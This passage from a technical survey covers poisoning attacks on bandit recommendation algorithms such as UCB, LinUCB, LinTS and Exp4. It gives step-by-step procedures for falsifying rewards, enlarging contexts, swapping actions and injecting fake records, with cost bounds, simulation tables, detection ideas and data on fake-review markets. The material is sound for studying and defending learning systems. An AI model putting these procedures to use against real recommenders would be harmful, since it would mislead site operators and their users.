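Under the attack, epsilon-greedy picks the target whenever it chooses the arm with the highest average reward. The attacker cannot influence the rounds in which the algorithm explores at random, but these become rarer. In a simulation with two arms, a true gap of 0.1 between their mean rewards and an exploration probability of $1/t$ in round $t$, the bandit picked the inferior target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. It picked the better arm in the other 6 rounds, which is about what random exploration would produce.

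UCB explores differently. It returns to an arm when the arm's bonus has become large enough to make up for a poor average, so an attacker can discourage exploration by lowering the average further. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the score of arm $i$ in round $t$ is its average reward plus $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$, where $N_i$ is the number of times the bandit has picked it. If the attacker keeps a rival's average below the target's by an extra margin $m$, the bandit picks that rival at most

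$$2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{m^2}\log T$$

times. Over ten million rounds, this comes to 147 picks for $m = \sigma$ and 11 for $m = 4\sigma$. In a simulation of that length, the bandit picked the target in all but 2 rounds, compared with 156 rounds in total without the attack. Most of the cost came near the beginning, when a few large reductions pushed the rival's average far down.

An attacker who knows $T$ in advance can stop after one false reward per rival. After a single pick, a rival's bonus never exceeds $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, so the bandit won't pick it again if the recorded reward is below the target's average by slightly more than this. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and ten million rounds, the required drop is about 1.2. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes an attack that needs about as little tampering when $T$ is unknown. Each time the bandit returns to a rival,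 the attacker lowers that rival's average further, by an amount that grows by 10 per cent with each visit.

The total cost of this attack grows with $\sqrt{\log T}$, and Zuo proves that no attack on UCB can do substantially better. For epsilon-greedy, he proves that the cost must grow at least as fast as $\log T$, because a bandit that explores at random keeps trying the rival arms however low their estimated rewards are. UCB is therefore easier to attack than epsilon-greedy, even though it explores more carefully.

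These attacks are tailored to one algorithm. Liu and Shroff designed one, called ACE, for an attacker who does not know which algorithm the site runs. The attacker keeps averages $\hat\mu$ of the honest rewards and, whenever the bandit picks a rival $a$, lowers the reward by

$$\max\{0,\ \hat\mu_a - \hat\mu_{a^*} + \beta(N_a) + \beta(N_{a^*})\}.$$

This is a cautious estimate of how far the rival is ahead of the target $a^*$. It is high at first, when the margins are wide, and approaches the true gap as they shrink.

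Liu and Shroff compared ACE with the tailored attacks in simulations of 100,000 rounds. ACE had to change the rewards slightly more in total against epsilon-greedy and much more against UCB, because an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm cannot take advantage of UCB's bonus. They conclude that no good bandit algorithm can withstand an online attack. They infer this from low regret, but the inference has a gap that appeared when others extended the attack to contextual bandits.

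### Contextual ACE

In a contextual bandit, the best arm for one visitor may be the worst for another. The attacker therefore has to alter the rewards so that the target arm appears best for every visitor. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this when each arm has its own coefficients. Whenever the bandit picks another arm, the attacker replaces the reward with random noise that averages zero, but leaves the target's rewards unchanged.

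This attacker can see the context, the chosen arm and the true reward, but needs to know only the chosen arm to carry out the replacement, and doesn't need to estimate average rewards. Garcelon and colleagues assume that every arm has an expected reward above 0 and at most 1 for every visitor, so an arm whose rewards are all replaced with zero looks worse than the target for every visitor. On a news site, where rewards must be 0 or 1, the attacker could erase every click on articles other than the target.

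The earlier argument applies to a single target arm, except that each visitor's gap in the false world is now the target's own expected reward for that visitor, and $g$ is the smallest of these gaps. An attacker therefore needs much less tampering to promote a fairly popular target than one that some visitors almost never click. For LinUCB, Garcelon and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which the algorithm picks a rival arm is at most proportional to $(\log T)^2/g^2$, so halving $g$ makes the bound four times as large.

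They tested the attack on LinUCB, epsilon-greedy, LinTS (a linear version of Thompson sampling) and Exp4, which learns which of several advisers to follow. Each algorithm ran on 40 random problems of a million rounds. Some problems were synthetic, with 10 arms and 30 features, and the others used joke ratings from the Jester dataset and film ratings from MovieLens. The table gives the share of rounds in which each algorithm picked the target, before and after the attack.

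| Algorithm | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinUCB | 8.7% → 99.6% | 2.4% → 86.2% | 2.5% → 93.2% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 11.1% → over 99.9% | 2.2% → over 99.9% | 0.3% → 99.9% |
| LinTS | 9.2% → 97.8% | 2.3% → 78.5% | 3.0% → 84.6% |
| Exp4 | 9.4% → 99.4% | 2.9% → 98.8% | 1.8% → 93.4% |

The attack took control of every algorithm, but it sometimes had to falsify many rewards. On Jester, LinTS picked jokes other than the attacker's target in about 215,000 of the million rounds, and the attacker had to falsify the reward in each of those rounds. This is probably because LinTS had to learn 35 coefficients for each of 40 jokes, and it stops picking a joke only after it has learned to predict a low reward for it.

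Garcelon and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which adjusts each reduction to the attacker's current estimates, as ACE does. On Jester, it raised the target's share from 78.5 to 97.7 per cent for LinTS and from 86.2 to 92.1 per cent for LinUCB. This is probably because the early estimates are so imprecise that the attacker subtracts the maximum of 1, which pushes the other arms' average rewards below zero and drives the bandit away from them sooner.

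### How much the argument depends on its assumptions

Limits on the rewards rule out the most efficient attacks. To keep UCB away from a rival for ten million rounds, a single false reward has to be about 1.2 below the target's average, which is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded or discrete rewards would need a new analysis. Contextual ACE stays within a lower limit on average rewards, but it only works if the target's average is above that limit. If nobody clicks the target article, erasing all other clicks produces a tie. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues prove that when an attacker adds fake records and the target's true average is very close to the minimum, the most efficient attack has to promote the target as well as suppress its rivals.

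When click rates are low, it can also take many rounds before a sublinear amount of tampering is small relative to the number of rounds. Suppose a site with 20 articles uses the same version of UCB with $\sigma = 0.5$, which is safe for any reward between 0 and 1. The target has a click rate of 3 per cent, the others have 5 per cent, and the attacker erases every click on the others. The bandit keeps showing each of the other articles until that article's bonus falls below the target's score, which takes many displays because the target's score is so low.

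| Visits | Displays of each rival | All rivals' share of visits | Clicks erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | about 22,000 | 42% | about 21,000 |
| 100 million | about 44,000 | 0.8% | about 42,000 |

A hundredfold increase in visits only doubles the attack's cost, as the theory predicts. But after a million visits, the attacker controls little more than half of the displays. An attacker who erases clicks can't steer a bandit faster than it learns, and a cautious bandit learns slowly when click rates are low.

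The false rewards should also have fixed averages, because regret guarantees for ordinary bandits assume this. In Contextual ACE, the non-target arms always have an average reward of zero, so the guarantee applies. In ACE, the attacker reduces these arms' rewards by less as its estimates improve, so their averages change from round to round. Garcelon and colleagues point out that an algorithm with low regret when average rewards are fixed may not have low regret when they change, which leaves a gap in Liu and Shroff's conclusion about all algorithms.

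The gap seems to matter more for the proof than in practice. Jun and colleagues prove directly that their changing rewards steer epsilon-greedy and UCB, and Garcelon and colleagues prove directly that an attack on LinUCB works. The adaptive version also did well in all of their tests.

Garcelon and colleagues prove that both versions of their attack work at sublinear cost even on Exp4, an algorithm built for changing rewards, provided that one of its advisers recommends the target nearly all the time. In their experiment, they made one of the ten advisers always recommend the target. Their proof does not apply unless Exp4's designers happen to have included such an adviser.

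An attack is easier to detect when the false rewards change over time. The attack on UCB by Jun and colleagues leaves the first reward of each arm unaltered, and the later ones can be far lower. The homogeneity test in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* detects this attack with high probability whenever it is likely to succeed. The noise in Contextual ACE is consistent from the start, and Garcelon and colleagues consider it hard to detect unless the site's operator already knows roughly what reward each arm should give. For example, a publisher would know this for a section that has always drawn clicks.

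The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker has access in every round. Garcelon and colleagues write that their attack may be hardly feasible in practice, because sites generally protect these channels with authentication and encryption. How much access the attacker needs depends on the limits on rewards. If rewards can take any value, a few extreme ones at the beginning can be enough. If the attacker can only erase clicks, it may have to interfere again each time a rival is displayed.

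When such an attacker loses access, the bandit begins to learn from honest clicks. In the example with 20 articles, each rival has about 22,000 displays without a recorded click after a million visits. The site would recover, but a rival with a true click rate of 5 per cent would need about 33,000 honest displays to bring its recorded average up to the target's 3 per cent.

An attacker who can rewrite whole records needs access only once if LinUCB updates in batches. Garcelon and colleagues show that falsifying $(K-1)d$ records in one batch, where $d$ is the number of features, is enough to make LinUCB pick the target in every later round with high probability. With 20 articles and six features, that is 114 records. However, for a million rounds, each false context would have to be more than a thousand times as long as any genuine one, so a simple check on the range of the features would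 reject it.

### When the arms share their coefficients

None of the bandits above shares coefficients between arms. Wang, Xu and Wang proved that when all arms share one unknown coefficient vector $\theta$, there can be target arms that no attacker can promote at sublinear cost. In this model, an arm with known features $x_a$ has an expected reward of $x_a^\top\theta$. A site might use it to estimate how much an article's topic or length affects clicks and apply the result to every article, including new ones.

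Here the attack's own success can lead the bandit to prefer a rival. Suppose the target has features $(1, 0)$ and an honest reward of 1, and a rival has features $(2, 0)$. If the attack succeeds, the bandit picks the target in almost every round and sees its honest reward, so it learns that the first coefficient is 1 and estimates the rival's reward as 2. The attacker can report low rewards whenever the bandit picks the rival, but the far more numerous honest rewards from the target outweigh them. Changing the target's own rewards would require altering a fixed share of all rounds, so the attack's cost would no longer be sublinear.

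A rival with features $(2, 1)$ is easier to suppress. The target's rewards contain no information about the second coefficient, so the attacker can choose rewards that make it look like −2, and the rival's reward then appears to be $2 - 2 = 0$. But if another rival has features $(2, -1)$, the same false coefficient makes its reward appear to be 4. For any second coefficient $b$, the two rivals' rewards appear to be $2 + b$ and $2 - b$, so at least one of them is 2 or more, which is higher than the target's.

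Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test. Let $\tilde x$ be the features of the target. They split the true coefficient vector into a part $\theta_\parallel$ that points in the direction of $\tilde x$ and a remainder at right angles to it. The target's honest rewards determine the first part, and the attacker can replace the remainder with any false vector $\theta_\perp$ that satisfies the constraints of this problem:

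$$\max_{\epsilon,\ \theta_\perp}\ \epsilon\quad\text{such that}\quad \tilde x^\top\theta_\parallel \ \ge\ \epsilon + x_a^\top(\theta_\parallel+\theta_\perp)\quad\text{for every rival } a,$$

$$\tilde x^\top\theta_\perp = 0,\qquad \|\theta_\parallel+\theta_\perp\|_2\le 1.$$

The first constraint puts the target ahead of every rival by at least $\epsilon$. The second leaves the target's own expected reward unchanged. The third limits the false coefficients to length at most 1, as the model assumes for the real ones. The small examples above ignore this limit. If the largest possible $\epsilon$ is positive, an attacker who knows the true coefficients can steer any low-regret algorithm towards the target at sublinear cost, by the same false-world argument as before. If the largest possible $\epsilon$ is zero or negative, ordinary LinUCB with a suitable $\lambda$ resists every attack whose cost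 is sublinear.

The proof of the second claim is by contradiction. If an attack succeeded, LinUCB would pick the target nearly always, and the attacker's sublinear changes would become negligible next to the unaltered rewards, so LinUCB's estimate in the target's direction would approach the true value. The target's exploration bonus would also shrink faster than its rivals' bonuses, so the target could keep the highest score only if its estimated reward exceeded every rival's. LinUCB's coefficients would then satisfy the constraints with a positive $\epsilon$, which contradicts the result of the test. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) extends this kind of test to a class of sequential decision problems.

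If each arm had its own coefficients, the target's reward of 1 would imply nothing about the reward of the rival with features $(2, 0)$, so the attacker could make the rival's reward appear to be 0 and the bandit would choose the target. Wang and colleagues show that bandits without context also always pass the test, because they are equivalent to a shared model in which the feature vectors of all arms are at right angles. Earlier researchers had therefore unknowingly studied only cases in which an attack is possible.

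Sharing coefficients makes some arms hard to promote, but the attacker may still be able to promote another arm on the same site. An attacker with a large enough budget can also falsify a protected arm's own rewards round after round.

The test uses the true coefficients, which the attacker normally has to estimate. Wang and colleagues propose a two-stage attack. In the first stage, the attacker falsifies the rewards of all arms so that the target looks best. The learner then picks the target often, which lets the attacker measure its unfalsified reward. The attacker then runs the test with this estimate and either gives up or begins the main attack. Against LinUCB, the best length for the first stage is about $\sqrt T$ rounds, and the total cost grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. This is sublinear, but much more than the logarithmic costs for bandits without context. Over a million rounds, ignoring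 constants, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000 and $\log T$ is about 14.

In simulations with 30 arms, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, Wang and colleagues redrew problems until they found ones that passed the test. The two-stage attack steered LinUCB to the target in most rounds, but it changed rewards by more in total than an attacker who knew the coefficients would have. It also depends on unbounded rewards, because at the start of the second stage the attacker has to correct all the target's false rewards from the first stage with a single reward. If the first stage included 1,000 picks of the target with an error of 0.3 each, that one reward would be off by 300.

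## What can an attacker do by changing only contexts or actions?

Some rewards are hard to falsify. Garcelon and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a visitor's device cannot easily change a reward such as a purchase. But the attacker may be able to change the context the learner receives, or swap the arm it chose for another. The learner then records a genuine reward with the wrong context or arm. Ma and colleagues left the poisoning of contexts to future work, and two years later Garcelon and colleagues described what they believe to be the first effective attack of this kind on a contextual bandit.

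### Enlarged contexts

Their main context attack targets LinUCB and works as follows:

1. A visitor with context $x$ arrives. The attacker works out which arm LinUCB would pick.
2. If it is the target arm, the attacker does nothing. If it is a rival, the attacker multiplies every entry of $x$ by a factor $s$ greater than 1 and passes $sx$ to LinUCB.
3. LinUCB picks the same rival as before, because multiplying a context by a positive number does not change the ranking of the arms.
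4. The visitor responds as usual, and LinUCB records the genuine reward next to the enlarged context.

The attack therefore changes what LinUCB learns from that round but not what the visitor sees. Suppose there is one feature, a visitor's true context is 1, and a rival yields an average reward of 0.8 per unit of context. The attacker shows LinUCB a context of 2. LinUCB receives a reward of about 0.8 for two units and estimates that the rival yields 0.4 per unit. If the target yields 0.5 per unit, LinUCB now ranks it above the rival.

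The same thing happens with many features. If the attacker enlarges all the contexts in a rival's records by the factor $s$, ridge regression gives

$$\tilde\theta_a = \left(\lambda I + s^2X_a^\top X_a\right)^{-1}sX_a^\top y_a = \frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{\lambda}{s^2}I + X_a^\top X_a\right)^{-1}X_a^\top y_a.$$

The expression after $1/s$ is LinUCB's estimate from the true contexts, but with a weaker pull towards zero. The attack divides both this estimate and the exploration bonus by $s$. False rewards cannot directly reduce the bonus. After 100 displays of the rival in the example, with $\lambda = 1$ and an exploration constant of 1, LinUCB's estimate for a visitor with context 1 is 0.40 instead of 0.79, and its bonus is 0.05 instead of 0.10. Long contexts make the rival look both worse and better explored, so LinUCB is less likely to choose it again.

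The factor has to be larger than the ratio of the rival's expected reward to the target's, which is 1.6 in the example. An attacker who does not know the rivals' rewards can use a lower bound $\nu$ on the target's expected reward. Garcelon and colleagues set the factor to $s = 2/\nu$. They assume that no arm has an expected reward above 1, so every rival then appears to have an expected reward of at most $\nu/2$, which is at most half the target's. They argue that an advertiser could estimate $\nu$ from earlier campaigns for the same product. The attacker can also choose several target arms, and then only one of them needs an expected reward of at least $\nu$ for any given visitor.

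With this factor, LinUCB can pick a rival only while it knows little about that rival:

1. With high probability, the target's score is at least its true expected reward, and therefore at least $\nu$.
2. The attack divides the rival's score by $2/\nu$. To reach $\nu$, the score that LinUCB would have computed from the true contexts must be at least 2.
3. That score is at most the rival's true expected reward plus twice its bonus. The expected reward is at most 1, so the bonus must be at least 0.5.

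LinUCB can't pick a rival often, because each new record of the rival shrinks its bonus. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which LinUCB picks a rival, and the total length of the changes to the contexts, grow at most as $(\log T)^3$. In their abstract, they describe the total change as logarithmic, which is lower than the bound they prove, but both are sublinear.

The proof requires the enlarged contexts to stay within LinUCB's maximum context length $L$, so the true contexts can be no longer than $\nu L/2$. If the target's reward is always at least 0.5, the enlargement factor is 4 and the true contexts can be up to a quarter of the maximum. But if $\nu$ is a click rate of 3 per cent, the factor is 67 and the true contexts can be only 1.5 per cent of the maximum. The attacker can shorten any enlarged context that exceeds $L$, but then the bound on the cost no longer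 applies.

Some common designs would stop the attack. If a site includes a constant feature equal to 1 in every context, enlarging a context changes that feature to 2 or 67, which a one-line check would catch. Rescaling every context to length 1 before using it would undo the enlargement.

In their experiments, Garcelon and colleagues set 30 per cent of the arms as targets and gave the attacker the exact value of $\nu$. The context vectors were often too long for the theorem to apply. The table gives the average share, over 20 runs of a million rounds each, of rounds in which each algorithm picked a target arm before and after the attack.

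| Algorithm | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinUCB | 28.9% → 98.6% | 26.6% → 98.4% | 31.1% → 99.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 25.7% → 89.7% | 25.9% → 99.9% | 31.8% → 99.9% |
| LinTS | 27.2% → 30.9% | 26.1% → 97.3% | 33.2% → 98.8% |

On Jester and MovieLens, these percentages for LinUCB and LinTS are higher than those for Contextual ACE, but the comparison is misleading. Contextual ACE had to promote a single arm, while this attacker succeeded whenever the algorithm picked any of a dozen jokes out of 40.

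On the synthetic data, the attack had almost no effect on LinTS. The attacker has to predict the algorithm's choice, and LinTS chooses partly at random. If the attacker expects a rival arm and enlarges the context, but LinTS then picks a target arm, the false record lowers the target's estimate instead. Garcelon and colleagues suspect this is what happened. An attacker who could alter the context after the choice, for instance in the log, would avoid this problem, because the attack does not depend on changing the choice.

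An attacker who cannot see the algorithm's estimates can record which arm it picks for each context, train a substitute model to imitate those choices, and use the substitute to compute false contexts. The bandit keeps learning, so the attacker has to retrain the substitute regularly, and random exploration makes individual choices harder to predict.

### One visitor's context

Garcelon and colleagues also consider an attacker who controls the context of only one user. Malware on the user's computer could, for example, alter cookies or the browsing history that a site uses to describe its visitors. The researchers think such changes are subtler than false clicks and harder to detect. The attack needs no access to the site's internal channels, but it is still white-box because the attacker must know all of the algorithm's current estimates.

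The aim here is to change the algorithm's choice immediately. Let $x^*$ be the user's true context. The attacker looks for the smallest change $y$ that puts the target ahead by a margin $\epsilon$:

$$\min_y\ \|y\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad \text{score}_{a^*}(x^*+y)\ \ge\ \epsilon + \text{score}_a(x^*+y)\quad\text{for every rival } a.$$

For the user, this works like a deployment-time attack, since the site treats one kind of visitor as another. But LinUCB also learns from the visit by recording the user's real response with the false context. This changes its estimates, so the attacker has to solve the problem again at the next visit.

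No such change exists for some target arms. LinUCB keeps a set of plausible coefficient vectors for each arm, given the data, and scores the arm by the highest reward that any of them would give. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the attack is possible if and only if some plausible vector for the target lies outside the convex hull of the rivals' plausible vectors (the set of all weighted averages of those vectors).

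With a single feature, the confidence sets are intervals. Suppose the plausible reward per unit of context is between 0.1 and 0.3 for one rival, between 0.7 and 0.9 for another, and between 0.4 and 0.6 for the target. The better rival has the highest score for every positive context and the weaker rival has the highest score for every negative one, so no context the attacker chooses can put the target first. The attack would be possible if LinUCB had tried the target so seldom that its interval ran from 0 to 1. It would also be possible if the target were clearly worse than both rivals and the site accepted negative contexts.

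The target's bonus makes the optimisation problem non-convex and slow to solve. Garcelon and colleagues therefore also test a relaxed version that ignores this bonus, so the target must win on its estimated reward alone. This version is faster, but its condition is stricter than necessary, so it can fail where the exact attack succeeds.

They attacked one of 100 equally common contexts. The target was the arm with the lowest expected reward for that user, which the algorithms almost never picked without an attack. The table gives the success rates, averaged over 40 runs.

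| Attack | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinUCB, exact | 88.3% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| LinUCB, relaxed | 13.8% | 97.8% | 4.1% |
| Epsilon-greedy, exact | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| LinTS, relaxed | 18.2% | 80.5% | 5.6% |

Epsilon-greedy has no exploration bonus, so the exact attack on it is an ordinary quadratic program. No known method computes the exact probability that LinTS picks the target, so the attacker has to use an approximation that aims for a probability of at least 95 per cent.

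Garcelon and colleagues attribute the relaxed attacks' good results on Jester to the geometry of the data. Only 5 per cent of Jester's coefficient vectors lie inside the convex hull of the others, compared with 20 per cent in the synthetic data. This cannot be the full explanation, because the relaxed attacks did worst on MovieLens, where the share is only 8 per cent.

The attacker has to falsify the context at every visit, because the attack doesn't try to make LinUCB prefer the target for the user's true context, $x^*$. The total amount of tampering therefore grows linearly with the number of visits. If the malware disappears, the site goes back to choosing an article for $x^*$, although the false records remain in its data.

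### Swapped actions

In an action attack, the learner picks one arm and the attacker replaces it with another. On a news site, LinUCB might choose article A while the attacker makes the page show article B. If the visitor clicks on B, LinUCB records a click for A. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant that wants a recommendation system to show it more often.

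Their attacker leaves the learner alone when it picks the target. When it picks a rival, the attacker flips a weighted coin. With probability $p$ the attacker carries out the target arm, and otherwise the arm with the lowest expected reward for this visitor. Let $m$ be the target's expected reward for the visitor and $w$ that of the worst arm. The attacker first chooses a discount $\eta$ and then sets

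$$p = \frac{(1-\eta)m-w}{m-w},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad p\,m+(1-p)\,w = (1-\eta)m.$$

Suppose the target's mean reward is 0.5, the worst arm's is 0.1 and the discount is 0.2. Then $p = (0.4-0.1)/(0.5-0.1) = 0.75$. Rewards average 0.5 in three quarters of the swapped rounds and 0.1 in the rest, so every rival appears to have a mean reward of 0.4, even one whose true mean is 0.9.

An attacker who can change what visitors see should occasionally replace a rival with the worst arm, which makes the rivals look worse than the target, so the learner stops choosing them. If the attacker displayed the target every time, every rival would look exactly as good as the target, so the learner would keep choosing rivals and the attacker would have to keep swapping forever.

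Using only the worst arm would make the rivals look even less attractive. But when different visitors have different worst arms, the expected reward that the learner observes would no longer be a linear function of the context, so the guarantees of a linear bandit would not apply. With the mixture, the observed expected reward from a rival is always $1-\eta$ times the target's expected reward. For every rival, LinUCB learns approximately the target's coefficients multiplied by $1-\eta$, and the target looks best for every visitor.

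The argument that uses the learner's regret to bound how much the attacker changes therefore works here, as it does for false rewards. Liu and Lai prove that any linear contextual bandit with sublinear regret will pick the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and that the number of swaps is sublinear. For LinUCB, that number grows at most as $(\log T)^2$.

### Why the target must not be the worst arm

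An attacker who falsifies rewards can report 0 for an arm that really pays 0.9. An attacker who swaps actions can only give the learner rewards that some real arm produces, and no mixture of arms pays less on average than the worst one. If the target is the worst arm, every swap makes a rival look at least as good as the target. Liu and Lai therefore assume that for every visitor some arm is worse than the target by a minimum proportion:

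$$w \le (1-2\eta)m.$$

The target doesn't have to be the best arm for anyone. But the assumption fails if there are only two arms and the target is the worse one. The attacker could still play the better arm whenever the learner picks the target, so that the target appears to earn the better arm's rewards. This would require a swap in nearly every round, so the number of swaps would grow linearly with the number of rounds.

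The assumption also limits how bad the attacker can make the rivals look. In the example, the largest permitted discount is 0.4, which makes the rivals look worth 0.3, or 0.2 less than the target. Contextual ACE makes rivals look worth 0, which would create a gap of 0.5. As with false rewards, halving the gap quadruples the bound for LinUCB.

This makes a large difference when click rates are low. In the earlier example of a site with 20 articles, the target has a click rate of 3 per cent and the rivals have 5 per cent. Suppose that one rival instead has only 1 per cent. The site uses the same version of UCB, which ignores context, so the attacker can use the worst article in every swap, and every rival then appears to have a click rate of 1 per cent. Over a million visits, UCB would still pick rivals about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent when the attacker erases the rivals'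 clicks.

The rewards in an action attack are real visitors' responses, so checking that they have allowed values, such as 0 or 1, would not reveal the attack. To detect it, the site would have to compare the arm the learner chose with the one the visitor saw.

### Swapping actions without knowing the rewards

The attack described above requires the attacker to know every arm's coefficients. In Liu and Lai's black-box version, the attacker knows neither the coefficients nor the algorithm, and sees only the contexts, the learner's choices and the rewards. The attacker still needs to know a discount that satisfies the assumption for every visitor.

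This attacker learns the coefficients during the attack. The learner credits each reward to the arm it chose, but the attacker knows which arm was actually pulled. The attacker's estimates therefore approach the true coefficients, while the learner's estimates for the rival arms approach the false values.

To find the worst arm, the attacker reverses LinUCB by subtracting an uncertainty margin from each arm's estimated reward and picking the arm with the lowest result. This ensures that arms that might be the worst are tried. The attacker then calculates $p$ from the current estimates and keeps it between $1/2$ and $1-\eta$, the range in which the correct value must lie.

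A successful attack also leaves the attacker few rounds in which to learn about the other arms, because the learner soon stops choosing them. The attacker makes better use of these rounds by weighting the rewards. If the worst arm had a 25 per cent chance of being carried out, the attacker multiplies its reward by 4 when it is carried out and counts 0 when it is not. The average is still correct, and every swapped round contributes to the estimate.

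Against LinUCB, the number of swaps in the black-box attack grows at most as $(\log T)^3$, one factor of $\log T$ more than in the white-box attack.

Liu and Lai tested both versions over a million rounds with 10 arms and six features, and averaged the results of ten runs. Without an attack, no algorithm picked the target in more than 1.8 per cent of rounds. The table gives each algorithm's share under the white-box attack, then under the black-box attack.

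| Algorithm | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epsilon-greedy | 98.2% / 97.3% | 97.2% / 93.9% | 98.0% / 93.5% |
| LinUCB | 98.1% / 91.6% | 91.2% / 87.5% | 96.9% / 88.7% |
| LinTS | 98.1% / 91.8% | 90.8% / 86.3% | 95.7% / 82.5% |

The black-box attacker loses between 1 and 13 percentage points. The attacker swaps arms only when the learner picks a non-target arm, so the table also gives an upper limit on the number of swaps. For LinTS on MovieLens, that limit is about 175,000 in a million rounds, or more than one round in six. The number of swaps grew sublinearly in all the tests, but it was still not small after a million rounds.

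Liu and Lai's earlier paper, *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020), introduced this kind of attack for bandits that ignore context. In that setting, the number of swaps needed to control UCB grows only as $\log T$. Their *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) extends the contextual version to generalized linear models, which pass the weighted sum of the features through a fixed curve, for example one that keeps a predicted click rate between 0 and 1.

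### Which data are easiest to control?

Liu and Lai consider reward attacks the easiest of the three to carry out and context attacks the most difficult. Their ranking reflects how directly the attacker determines what the learner observes:

| Attacker changes | When | What the learner records | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards | After the choice | A false reward for the right arm and context | The range of permitted rewards |
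| Actions | After the choice, before the reward | Another arm's genuine reward | The target must not be the worst arm |
| Contexts | Before the choice | A genuine reward with a false context | The permitted size of contexts, and the need to predict the choice |

This ranking assumes that the attacker already has access. Garcelon and colleagues are more concerned with how an attacker would get it, and contexts can be the easiest to reach. Much of a site's information about its visitors comes from their own devices, so malware on those devices can alter it without breaking into the site. Malware can fake clicks in the same way, but purchases are harder to fake. The site chooses which article to send, so changing actions for all visitors would require access to its servers or network, but malware could replace the article shown on an infected device.

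If the attacker relies on malware on visitors' devices, the number of infected devices matters more than the type of data the malware changes. The sublinear guarantees for attacks on rewards, contexts and actions all assume that the attacker can intervene whenever the learner picks an action other than the attacker's target. If malware controls one visitor's device in a hundred, the learner still gets unaltered records from the other 99, so the proofs do not apply.

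## What if the attacker can only add fake records?

A restaurant owner who wants more recommendations from an app usually can't alter the records of other people's visits, but can open accounts and submit reviews. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that earlier work gave such attackers unrealistic powers and an unrealistic limit. In that work, attackers could overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers round after round, or enter ratings far outside the permitted scale, which nobody can do in practice. They also couldn't review restaurants the app had not recommended, although anyone with a fake account can.

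### Paid reviews on Amazon

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, watched private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Between March and October 2020, they found about 23 groups a day. The average group had 16,000 members and received 568 new requests for reviews each day. A reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back through PayPal, sometimes with a commission. The researchers collected a sample of roughly 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews.

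The sellers bought only positive reviews of their own products. The researchers think a fake bad review of a competitor costs more, because the seller has to pay the full price of the competitor's product. It probably also helps less, since the customers it drives away may go to another competitor instead.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2020) found that when sellers bought reviews for their products, average ratings and the number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of the reviews of these products, compared with 23 per cent for competing products. The median delay before deletion was 53 days, so a system that learned from the reviews would have had weeks to act on them.

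A US rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024. The Federal Trade Commission sent warnings to ten companies in December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. BCLP's *Early Reviews Are In* explains that the rule also bans selling or using fake followers and views to misrepresent influence on social media. There is less evidence about fake clicks. Zeng, He and colleagues mention click fraud in advertising but do not document a case. The Amazon studies show that people can buy valid-looking records in large numbers, but they do not show anyone attacking a bandit.

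### Adding records while the bandit runs

In the model that Zeng, He and colleagues propose, the attacker can add batches of fake records at chosen moments but cannot change genuine rewards. Each fake record consists of an arm and a reward within the permitted range. The bandit treats it like any other record, updating the arm's average reward and adding one to the arm's count. The attack succeeds if the bandit picks the target arm in all but a vanishing share of genuine rounds, while the number of fake records stays sublinear in the total number of rounds.

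Because a fake record raises the arm's count, it also shrinks the exploration bonus, which a falsified reward cannot do directly. The main attack on UCB uses both effects. As before, an arm's score after $N$ records is its average plus $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N}$. The attacker chooses a constant $\delta_0$ and deals with each rival as follows:

1. Wait until the bandit has picked the rival $N = \log T/\delta_0^2$ times. From then on, the rival's bonus can't exceed $3\sigma\delta_0$ before round $T$.
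2. Calculate the benchmark $\ell = \hat\mu_{a^*} - 2\beta - 3\sigma\delta_0$, where $\hat\mu_{a^*}$ is the target's current average and $\beta$ is the error margin from the earlier online attacks. The target's average is unlikely ever to fall below $\hat\mu_{a^*} - 2\beta$.
3. Add fake records of the rival with the lowest permitted reward, $r_{\min}$, until the rival's average $\hat\mu$ has fallen to $\ell$. This takes
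$$n = N\,\frac{\hat\mu-\ell}{\ell-r_{\min}}$$
records.

The rival's score is now at most $\ell + 3\sigma\delta_0 = \hat\mu_{a^*} - 2\beta$, so the target stays ahead until the end.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $\delta_0 = 0.2$ and a million rounds, the attacker waits until UCB has picked the rival 346 times. If the rival's average is 0.8, the benchmark is 0.2 and the lowest reward is 0, the attacker then adds 1,038 fake records with reward 0. UCB's bonus grows so slowly with time that UCB doesn't pick a suppressed rival with $N$ records again until about round $\exp(N\delta_0^2)$. That is about a million rounds for 346 records and about a trillion for 692. The number of fake records per rival therefore grows only with $\log T$.

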